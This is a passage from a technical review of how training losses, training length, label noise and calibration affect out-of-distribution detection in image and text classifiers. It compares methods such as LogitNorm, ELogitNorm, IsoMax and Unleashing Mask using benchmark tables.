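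| Cross-entropy | 49.5 | 91.6 | 12.80 | 10.91 |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 57.6 | 73.3 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| LogitNorm | 15.7 | 96.9 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

The penalty shortened the logits about as much as LogitNorm did, but detection got worse, so shortening the logits is not enough to improve detection. Logits for familiar images were 1.2 times as long as those for novel images under cross-entropy, 1.1 times under the penalty and 3 times under LogitNorm. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why removing length from the loss makes length such a good signal of familiarity.

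LogitNorm had little effect on accuracy in these experiments. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% with LogitNorm and 94.8% with cross-entropy, and on CIFAR-100 it was 75.1% and 75.2%. A LogitNorm network's raw confidence is far too low. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 67%, which implies an average confidence of about 28% for a network that is right 95% of the time. Rescaling the logits with a single fitted temperature cut the error to 0.4%.

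On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm raised the average AUROC from 75.1% to 85.7%, but the gain varied between datasets. It was 14 points on house numbers and only 1.5 points on photographs of scenes. Another large gain, 15 points, was on a resized version of LSUN, which is also a set of scene photographs. Zhang and colleagues exclude that version from their benchmark because its images contain artefacts that make detection trivial.

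### LogitNorm on a common benchmark

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark includes a near-novelty test and a dataset with more than a hundred classes, neither of which Wei and colleagues had. The table gives AUROC, in percent, averaged over near and far novelty, for ResNet-18s on the three smaller datasets and ResNet-50s on ImageNet.

| Training set | Cross-entropy, MSP | Cross-entropy, MLS | LogitNorm, MSP |
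|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 80.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 |

When both networks use MSP as the score, LogitNorm outperforms cross-entropy on every dataset, by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 2.5 points on the others. If the cross-entropy network uses MLS instead, LogitNorm's lead shrinks to less than a point on ImageNet-200 and almost nothing on full ImageNet, and cross-entropy does better on CIFAR-100.

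Both comparisons are informative, but MLS is arguably the fairer one. When logits are very small, the softmax is almost linear, and

MSP ≈ (1 + largest logit − mean logit) / K

A LogitNorm network produces short logit vectors, so its MSP ranks images much as the largest logit (MLS) does. A cross-entropy network can therefore get part of LogitNorm's advantage with MSP by switching to MLS, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, however, switching to MLS does not help, so LogitNorm must have improved the network itself.

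The averages also obscure opposite effects on near and far novelty. Outside CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised far AUROC with MSP by 3 to 6 points but lowered near AUROC by about 1 to 2 points.

### ELogitNorm

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm squeezes the features of a CIFAR-10 network into a few dominant directions, and that novel images cluster near the origin of the feature space. They argue that the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the features, so LogitNorm in effect scales each image by its distance from the origin and encourages this clustering.

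Ding and colleagues' proof of this proportionality includes a lower bound on the length of the logits that cannot hold in general when a network has more features than classes, because a long feature vector can then leave the logits almost unchanged. This applies to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features and ten classes. But they also measured both lengths and found that the two rise together, which supports the claim empirically.

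Their loss, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from f to the decision boundaries. If c is the predicted class and wₖ the final-layer weights for class k, then

D = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ≠c (z_c − zₖ) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / D) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / D) ]

Each term in D is the distance from f to the boundary where classes c and k have equal logits. As with LogitNorm, doubling every logit leaves the loss unchanged. But feature length, as a scaling factor, is zero only at the origin, while D is zero wherever all the classes tie, which for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is a flat region with 503 dimensions. Ding and colleagues argue that this keeps the features from collapsing to a single point. The loss also has no temperature to tune, whereas finding τ for LogitNorm means training several networks.

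With MSP as the score, near and far AUROC were, in percent:

| Training set | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 96.7 | 92.9 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 79.7 / 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 83.1 / 93.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.6 / 91.5 | 76.9 / 93.2 |

ELogitNorm recovers most of the near-novelty performance that LogitNorm loses, and it keeps or extends LogitNorm's gains on far novelty. On full ImageNet, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs instead of training from scratch, so the ImageNet row does not show what a full training run would do. Compared with cross-entropy on the three smaller datasets, ELogitNorm's accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points and LogitNorm's was 0.3 to 0.9 points lower.

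### IsoMax and focal loss

IsoMax also trains at one scale and computes its score at another. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the final linear layer with distances. The network learns one point mₖ in feature space for each class, called a prototype, and the logit for class k is the negative distance to it:

zₖ = −‖f − mₖ‖

loss = −log [ exp(E · z_y) / Σₖ exp(E · zₖ) ]

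Macêdo and colleagues set the multiplier E to 10 during training and remove it at test time. Suppose an image in a ten-class problem is one unit closer to its own prototype than to each of the others. In training, the right class gets a probability of .9996 and the loss is almost zero, so there is little pressure to widen the gap. At test time, the same image gets an MSP of only .23. The network can therefore fit its training set without producing near-certain probabilities at test time. The score is the negative entropy of the test-time probabilities, so all the classes contribute to it.

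Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets on house numbers with the logit multiplier E set to 1, 3 and 10. Higher values gave more spread-out probabilities and better detection on every novel dataset, but raising E above 10 made little difference. Detection was worse when they trained with E at 1 and rescaled the logits afterwards, so the multiplier also changes what the network learns. They also report better detection than with the ordinary loss, with no loss of accuracy, on the CIFAR datasets and with a small recurrent network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic.

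IsoMax's gains are hard to compare with LogitNorm's. Its image tests used resized TinyImageNet and LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because of their artefacts, and OpenOOD v1.5 doesn't include IsoMax among its training methods. IsoMax also changes the logits, the training scale and the score together. Macêdo and colleagues found that entropy was not much better than MSP on ordinary networks but considerably better on IsoMax networks, so the benefit depends on the combination.

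Focal loss, which was designed for object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right class:

loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y

With γ = 2, the factor is 0.25 when the right class has probability 0.5 and 0.01 when it has probability 0.9, so easy examples contribute very little to training. This should slow the growth of the logit norm but not stop it, because the loss still falls as p_y approaches 1. Any benefit for novelty detection is an inference. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) mentions focal loss but does not test it because it regards focal loss as a variant of cross-entropy.

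### Prototype, triplet and average-precision losses

Genç and colleagues compared cross-entropy with three losses that work in quite different ways.

Like IsoMax, prototype loss computes probabilities from the distances between an image's features and a prototype for each class, but it squares the distances. It also adds a term that pulls each image's features towards the prototype for its class.

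Triplet loss compares three images at a time: an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. If d is the squared distance between two images' features, then

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1)

The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by a margin of at least 1.

Average-precision (AP) loss depends only on ranking. For each class, it ranks the training images by their score for that class and measures how many images from other classes rank above the class's own. If a class has three images, ranked first, second and fourth, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is .92 and the loss is .08. The loss is zero once every image of the class ranks above all images from other classes, however small the margin.

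Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on each of three datasets, following the OpenOOD protocol, and tuned the settings for accuracy. They chose a score to suit each loss. Cross-entropy and AP networks used the entropy of the softmax output, and triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image. Prototype networks used entropy on CIFAR-10 and MSP on the other datasets. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, near AUROC and far AUROC, in percent.

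| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the triplet and AP losses were about half a point better than cross-entropy on near novelty and more than a point better on far novelty. These advantages disappeared on the datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had the best AUROC on near novelty and tied with triplet loss on far novelty, where results varied by around a point between runs. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy had the best AUROC on both near and far novelty. The triplet network's accuracy there was 18 points lower than the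 cross-entropy network's, probably because useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes.

AP loss stops falling once the ranking is right, so it does not push the network to lengthen its logits further. It was still slightly worse than cross-entropy on the two larger datasets. Like the failed length penalty, this suggests that removing the pressure toward ever-longer logits does not by itself improve detection.

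Each loss in the table has its own score, so the table can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. A developer can also use a distance score on the features of a cross-entropy network. The next table compares the near / far AUROC of the triplet results with that of KNN results from OpenOOD v1.5, which used the same architecture and datasets. It also includes CIDER, a contrastive method that pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

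| Training set | Cross-entropy, KNN | CIDER, KNN | Triplet, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 / 93.0 | 90.7 / 94.7 | 88.9 / 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 73.1 / 80.5 | 77.0 / 80.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 80.6 / 90.7 | 74.4 / 84.7 |

The cross-entropy network beats the triplet network in all six comparisons, although triplet loss trains distances directly. Triplet loss's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have come from the score used with it. The comparison is inexact because the networks come from separate experiments and the distance scores differ slightly. CIDER is clearly better than cross-entropy only on far novelty for CIFAR-10. On near novelty for CIFAR-100, it is seven points worse.

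### Supervised contrastive training

CIDER belongs to the same family as supervised contrastive training, which has two stages. The first stage trains the features alone, scaled to unit length. For an image with features f, let P be the other images of its class in the training batch. Then

loss = −(1/|P|) · Σₚ log [ exp(f · fₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(f · fₐ / τ) ]

where p runs over P and a runs over every other image in the batch. This pulls images of one class together and pushes the rest away. The second stage freezes the features and trains an ordinary linear classifier on them with cross-entropy, which gives the network logits and therefore an MSP.

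The CIDER results give little evidence of how well that MSP works, because CIDER trains no final linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore could not report its accuracy, and they scored it by distance. CSI, another contrastive method in their benchmark, had an accuracy of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 61.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.1% and 77.3% for cross-entropy. A fair test of supervised contrastive training would compare its MSP with that of an equally accurate cross-entropy network.

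### Losses that compress the features

A loss also determines how much a network's features retain about an image beyond its class. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured how tightly each loss groups the features of a class:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

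The distances are cosine distances, which depend on the angle between feature vectors. Kornblith and colleagues then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them for other tasks, such as recognising car models. The table shows six of the losses.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | .35 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | .42 | 54.8 |
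| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | .43 | 56.1 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | .52 | 45.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | .64 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | .85 | 15.3 |

Logit normalisation in this table is the same loss as LogitNorm. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax uses the cosine between the features and each class's weights as the logit. Every loss except squared error was significantly more accurate than plain cross-entropy, and all of them separated the classes more. Across the nine losses, greater separation was associated with worse transfer to other tasks (rank correlation −.93).

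Kornblith and colleagues did not test novelty detection, but their results suggest why LogitNorm is weak on near novelty. A loss that groups each class more tightly may make the network more likely to map an unfamiliar object onto a known class, as Li and colleagues' network mapped dogs onto cats. This effect can grow while ImageNet accuracy stays the same. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature of cosine softmax from .04 to .08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from .56 to .77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45% to 26%.

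Neural collapse is the extreme form of this compression, in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out evenly. This could help or hurt detection. If familiar images occupy only a few points, a novel image that lands anywhere else is easy to spot, but one that the network maps onto a class point is impossible to detect.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that collapse helps detection. It compares the main encoder and a projector in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The projector's features had collapsed much further, with a within-class spread of 0.09 compared with 3.79 in the encoder. Averaged over eight other datasets, the detection error was 69% for the projector and 91% for the encoder. The encoder did better at transfer to those datasets, with an error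 of 57% compared with 84% for the projector.

So features can be worse for learning new classes but better for detecting them, which makes Kornblith and colleagues' transfer results weaker evidence about novelty detection. This evidence is limited because the projector and encoder differ in more than their degree of collapse. The projector's benefit also varied widely. On a set of bird species, the detection error was 97% with the encoder and 56% with the projector, but on aircraft it was 99% with both.

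### Same score, similar accuracy

Ding and colleagues provide the best test of a new loss with the score held fixed, because they ran six post-hoc scores on both cross-entropy and ELogitNorm networks. The scores include MSP, KNN, fDBD (which uses the distance to the decision boundaries) and SCALE (which rescales the features before scoring). Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points within each pair of networks, so it can explain little of the difference in detection.

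On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm improved detection of both near and far novelty with every score. It also made the choice of score matter less. Far AUROC ranged from 86.5% to 93.2% with cross-entropy, but only from 96.6% to 96.9% with ELogitNorm. On CIFAR-100, far AUROC rose with all six scores, but near AUROC fell with all six, in one case by less than 0.1 points. On ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm raised far AUROC with five scores and left the sixth unchanged, but it lowered near AUROC with four, by as much as 4 points for SCALE. Ding and colleagues write that ELogitNorm consistently outperforms cross-entropy on both kinds of novelty, but this is not true of their near-novelty results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

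Because a developer can choose the score that works best with each loss, the table uses, for each network, whichever of the six scores has the highest average of near and far AUROC.

| Training set | Cross-entropy, best score | ELogitNorm, best score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9 (fDBD) | 94.8 (MSP) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.3 (KNN) | 82.4 (fDBD) |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.4 (SCALE) | 89.4 (KNN) |

These figures slightly overstate performance for both losses because the score was chosen using the test results. ELogitNorm's lead shrinks from about 3 points on CIFAR-10 to 1 point on CIFAR-100 and to nothing on ImageNet-200.

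On full ImageNet, using a better scoring method with a cross-entropy network improves detection more than training with a better loss. With MSP scoring, the ELogitNorm loss raised near AUROC by 0.9 points and far AUROC by 8. Zhang and colleagues kept the cross-entropy network and replaced MSP with ASH, a post-hoc method that reshapes the features before scoring. This raised near AUROC by 2.2 points and far AUROC by 10.5 without retraining.

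## Does training for longer help or hurt?

Too little training makes a classifier a poor novelty detector. But once a network is well trained, further training often doesn't improve detection, and it can make detection of far novelty worse even while accuracy is still rising. Papers that seem to disagree often measure different things. Some compare finished networks trained on schedules of different lengths. Others follow one network through training to find when detection peaks, or compare rules for choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to keep.

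These comparisons differ because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Most recipes lower it as training goes on, often along a cosine curve:

rate at epoch t = ½ · starting rate · (1 + cos(πt/T))

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and T is the number of epochs planned in advance. At epoch 60, the learning rate is still 35% of its starting value if T is 100, and 79% if T is 200. A checkpoint from epoch 60 of a 100-epoch run has not gone through the final phase of small steps, but a network trained on a 60-epoch schedule has. A peak in detection quality at epoch 60 of a 100-epoch run is therefore no reason to plan for 60 epochs.

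### Longer schedules

Longer training helps most clearly when a network is undertrained. Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet detector kept improving up to 600 epochs. In Xiong and colleagues' ImageNet-200 experiment, doubling training from 100 to 200 epochs made no difference to detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that a PixMix network trained for 180 epochs was more accurate than one trained for 90, but its mean AUROC was 0.8 points lower.

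*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) tested schedule length more systematically, with three Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for each cosine schedule of 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 epochs. Accuracy rose with every increase, but detection of house numbers seemed to get worse beyond 200 epochs. This result covers only one set of novel images, which differs greatly from CIFAR-10.

Epoch counts from different datasets are not directly comparable. The 20-class TinyImageNet task has at most 10,000 training images, so 600 epochs show the network at most 6 million images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs show the network 10 million. The TinyImageNet network may never have reached the stage at which the CIFAR-10 networks began to decline.

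Longer training can keep helping if the loss itself rewards detection. *ARES* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial outliers during training. The method's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.5% after 100 epochs to 9.4% after 200 and 8.5% after 500. This comparison provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers.

### A peak before the end of training

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked detection quality during individual training runs. They trained a DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule and measured FPR95 with the energy score. On three datasets of novel inputs, FPR95 was lowest around epoch 60 and then rose until the end of training.

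By epoch 60 the training loss was already small. After that, the network became more confident on both familiar and novel images, and the two groups' scores overlapped more. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the increased overlap, because accuracy and loss on the familiar test images were still improving.

The researchers saw novelty detection peak before the end of training under four learning-rate schedules, on both CIFAR datasets, and in a Wide ResNet as well as the DenseNet. They say that some intermediate checkpoint always does better than the final one. This alone is weak evidence that longer training hurts, because the best of many checkpoints will usually beat the last one by chance if it is chosen using the novel test images. The steady decline after the peak, in averages over several runs, is more convincing.

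### Do unusual images cause the decline?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. Neural networks tend to learn typical examples of a class first. At epoch 60, the training images that the DenseNet still misclassified lay close to class boundaries, and many looked unlike the rest of their class. The network can fit these images only by learning details specific to each one. According to the paper, this spreads out the features of familiar images and makes the network more confident on novel ones.

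To test this, they took the network from epoch 60 and ranked the training images by loss. They continued training one copy on a few hundred atypical (high-loss) images and another on the same number of typical ones. The epoch-60 network classified between 1% and 17% of the atypical images correctly, and all of the typical ones. The table gives FPR95, in percent, averaged over three sizes of training subset. The last column shows networks trained on the whole dataset for all 100 epochs and scored with energy. Those results come from separate runs, so they are only a rough guide.

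| Training set and network | Atypical images | Typical images | Ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 58.8 | 57.2 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 67.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 83.9 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 87.4 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

The atypical images led to a higher FPR95 in all 12 comparisons behind these averages. But for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the choice of images mattered much less than training on so few. Some of the extra damage from atypical images may come from larger weight changes rather than from memorising odd images, because images with a high loss change the weights much more than typical images that the network already classifies correctly.

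### Making a trained network forget

The paper's repair, Unleashing Mask (UM), starts from a fully trained network and raises its training loss to a level typical of an earlier stage. To find that level, the method switches off a small random share of the weights, about 2.5% for CIFAR-10, and measures the average loss of the damaged network on training images. Atypical images are the most sensitive to such damage, so the damaged network misclassifies them first. With L* for the measured loss, the method then trains the full network on familiar images with

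loss = |cross-entropy − L*| + L*

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. Training raises the cross-entropy when it is below L* and lowers it when it is above. The cross-entropy therefore settles near L*, which was 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 1.20 for CIFAR-100.

UM changes the weights, so it can reduce accuracy. A variant, UMAP, keeps the weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off when computing the novelty score. The original network still classifies the inputs, so accuracy stays the same, but a system that needs both a label and a score has to run each input through the network twice.

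The table gives FPR95 / AUROC in percent, using the energy score. The CIFAR rows average over seven novel datasets, of which only the other CIFAR dataset is near. The ImageNet row averages over four far datasets.

| Training set and network | Original | UM | UMAP | Accuracy, original → UM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 42.7 / 92.1 | 33.3 / 93.7 | 30.7 / 94.0 | 94.0 → 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 58.5 / 87.7 | 40.4 / 91.7 | 50.2 / 88.8 | 93.9 → 92.7 |
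| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 78.5 / 76.3 | 74.1 / 76.2 | 72.2 / 75.6 | 74.9 → 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.4 / 74.0 | 74.3 / 76.1 | 68.2 / 77.4 | 75.0 → 59.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 57.5 / 82.8 | 47.3 / 84.7 | 55.0 / 85.3 | not reported |

FPR95 fell in every row, by up to 18 points. UM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 10 to 16 points, so it must have made the network forget much more than a few atypical images. On CIFAR-10, twenty epochs of UM gave most of the benefit. The method trains without novel images, but Zhu and colleagues used a set of them to choose the share of weights to switch off.

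The averages also hide UM's failure on near novelty. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, UM left the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's FPR95 at 55% and lowered its AUROC from 89.0% to 88.3%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, UM cut AUROC from 75.3% to 66.1% for the DenseNet and from 77.5% to 63.9% for the Wide ResNet. The details a network learns late in training seem to help it tell similar objects apart, even if they make it overconfident on house numbers and textures.

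### Early stopping, weight decay and dropout

The usual remedies for overtraining are keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy, raising the weight decay, and using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Zhu and colleagues tried all three on CIFAR-10. Their standard weight decay was 0.0001. The table gives accuracy / FPR95 in percent, with FPR95 computed from the energy score.

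| Change | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (final checkpoint) | 93.7 / 38.3 | 93.9 / 58.5 |
| Checkpoint chosen by accuracy | 93.7 / 37.8 | 94.0 / 67.6 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 94.3 / 47.4 | 93.9 / 51.0 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 92.1 / 47.6 | 93.2 / 50.2 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 88.5 / 65.1 | 89.9 / 63.5 |
| Dropout 0.3 | 90.1 / 51.2 | 93.2 / 52.2 |
| Dropout 0.4 | 82.6 / 68.2 | 94.2 / 51.1 |
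| Dropout 0.5 | 75.3 / 68.2 | 93.9 / 52.8 |
| UM | 92.8 / 33.7 | 92.7 / 40.4 |
| UMAP | 93.7 / 36.1 | 93.9 / 50.2 |

For the Wide ResNets with weight decay of 0.001 and dropout of 0.3, another table in the paper gives accuracies one point higher.

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy did not find the stage of training with better novelty detection in either network. On the DenseNet, it changed almost nothing. On the Wide ResNet, it gave an FPR95 of 67.6%, worse than the final checkpoint's 58.5%, although its AUROC was slightly higher (88.1% against 87.7%). This would be expected if accuracy keeps rising until near the end of training, because the most accurate checkpoint would then be a late one.

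The paper concludes that methods against overfitting bring limited benefits for detection. This holds for the DenseNet, where every setting of weight decay and dropout raised FPR95 by at least nine points. On the Wide ResNet, however, most settings lowered FPR95 by six to eight points, and weight decay of 0.01 did as well as UMAP. Ordinary regularisation can therefore recover part of the lost detection performance in some networks, but a developer could not have identified those networks from the accuracy figures.

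### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, found a similar decline in text. They fine-tuned (trained further) three pretrained language encoders, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of newsgroup posts or the type of a question. The novel texts came from other datasets, including translation and logical-inference collections. They saved each network after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training steps and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

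They compared MSP and energy with two feature-based scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a text's features lie from those of training texts in the predicted class, accounting for how the features vary together. The paper's own score, TRUSTED, averages a text's features over all layers and measures how central that average is among training texts of the predicted class.

The networks had converged by about 3,000 steps, and the validation loss did not rise even after 20,000. Yet detection got worse with longer training for every score on every encoder, except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early, but the loss on familiar texts doesn't show when to stop, because it stayed level while detection declined.

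Each step used 32 texts, so a run of 20,000 steps used 640,000 texts, counting repeats. With a small dataset, the network trains on the same examples many times, and fine-tuning runs are often much shorter. The choice of novel texts is also loose, because the researchers treat any two of their datasets as a valid familiar and novel pair. This would allow one set of film reviews to count as novel for a network trained on another set with the same two labels. They also did not test whether the networks were memorising unusual texts. The three encoders date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than current language models, so the result may not carry over to classifiers built on those.

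### Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels offer a more direct test of memorisation. If a training image of a cat is labelled "dog", the network can fit it only by memorising it, and networks tend to do this late in training. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained three kinds of small image classifier on 22 sets of labels. Four sets were clean, six contained real mistakes made by annotators or found on shopping websites, and twelve contained artificial mistakes at the same rates. They used three random seeds and saved two checkpoints per run, then tested 20 detectors on the resulting 396 classifiers.

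The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The table shows the best AUROC (%) that any network achieved on CIFAR-10 with each score when the label errors came from human annotators.

| Score | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
| MLS | 91.3 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 83.5 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 |

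For each run, the researchers saved the final checkpoint and the one with the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation images. The earlier, best-accuracy checkpoint gave better detection for almost all of the 20 detectors. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results of Zhu and colleagues because the pooled comparison mostly reflects training with wrong labels, as only four of the 22 label sets were clean. With wrong labels, validation accuracy drops once the network starts to memorise the mistakes, so the best-accuracy checkpoint comes from before that point. With clean labels, accuracy keeps rising, so the best-accuracy checkpoint comes from near the end of training.

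Early stopping did not remove the damage from wrong labels, and memorisation is probably only part of the cause. Wrong labels also reduce accuracy, and in the median classifier, maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated misclassified familiar images from novel ones no better than chance.

Random label mistakes also act like label smoothing. If 9% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong and the mistakes fall evenly on the other nine classes, the average target for an image is .91 for the right class and .01 for each of the others. Label smoothing at its usual strength of 0.1 gives the same targets. A network would learn these softened probabilities even if it memorised none of the mistakes. The detection results fit this, since label smoothing harms logit and softmax scores more than distances between features. With 9% of labels wrong, the best AUROC for MSP was 85.2% with human mistakes and 82.4%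 with evenly spread ones, while KNN, which uses feature distances, reached 90.1% with both.

### Does memorisation explain the decline?

The evidence for memorisation is strongest for wrong labels, because there is independent reason to expect networks to memorise them late in training. Memorisation is also plausible for clean images, but logits keep growing under cross-entropy, partly because of typical images, and this growth would produce much the same pattern.

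UM's results don't distinguish between the two explanations, because holding the training loss at 0.10 (a probability of about .90 for the right class) both makes the network forget hard images and stops its confidence from growing. A better test would remove the atypical images from the start and let confidence grow as usual.

Wei and colleagues' results with LogitNorm suggest that logit growth matters a great deal on CIFAR-10. Making the logits longer does not lower their loss, but the network still trains on every image. It detected far novelty much better than a network trained with cross-entropy, so memorising unusual images did not prevent it from detecting far novelty well.

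Longer logits can't fully explain the decline in the text classifiers either. Scores based on features also got worse, so the features themselves must have changed. Neural collapse late in training is one possible change, but the limited evidence suggests that it can help detection, so the cause of the decline in text is still unknown.

Doubling the training schedule on ImageNet-200 did not lower AUROC, which suggests that memorisation does not always do serious harm, although the networks may have already memorised all they were going to in the first 100 epochs. The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence that memorised detail is not purely harmful, because making networks forget it lowered their AUROC on near novelty by 9 to 14 points.

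## Can a better-calibrated model be worse at spotting novel inputs?

Yes. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on familiar inputs, while novelty detection depends on whether familiar inputs score above novel ones. A change in training can bring confidence closer to accuracy and still cause novel inputs to score above familiar ones more often. This happened in the invented comparison of models A and B, and also in Lee and Cheon's real networks, where the smoothing strength with the lowest calibration error gave a worse AUROC than no smoothing.

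*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) points out that novel inputs come from a different distribution by definition, so good calibration on familiar data may not affect a model's confidence on novel inputs.

Calibration can also be perfect when the ranking is poor, as it is for a model that gives every input the same confidence. Fei Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain this by splitting the expected cross-entropy loss into three parts:

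expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Grouping loss arises when inputs with the same confidence score have different chances of being classified correctly. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of clear and blurred images and is right on 99% of the clear ones and 81% of the blurred ones. If it gives every image a confidence of .90, it has no calibration loss, because it is right 90% of the time overall, but it still has a grouping loss.

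### What temperature scaling does to the ranking

Temperature scaling, the simplest way to calibrate a trained network, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out familiar data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change.

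Dividing by a constant also keeps the order of the maximum logit scores (MLS), so temperature scaling cannot change their AUROC. For example, the fitted temperature that repaired the LogitNorm network's calibration on CIFAR-10 would not have changed the AUROC of a detector that uses MLS.

The order of the maximum softmax probabilities (MSP) can change. The table shows this for two inputs in a three-class problem.

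| Score | Input A: logits (2, 0, 0) | Input B: logits (2.2, 1, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | .787 | .769 |
| MSP, T = 4 | .452 | .559 |
| MLS, T = 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| MLS, T = 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Energy, T = 1 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| Energy, T = 4 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

If A is familiar and B is novel, MSP ranks them correctly at T = 1 and wrongly at T = 4. If B is familiar and A is novel, the higher temperature corrects the ranking. The energy score's ranking also reverses, but in the opposite direction.

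To see why, one can write MSP in terms of the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others:

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap / T))

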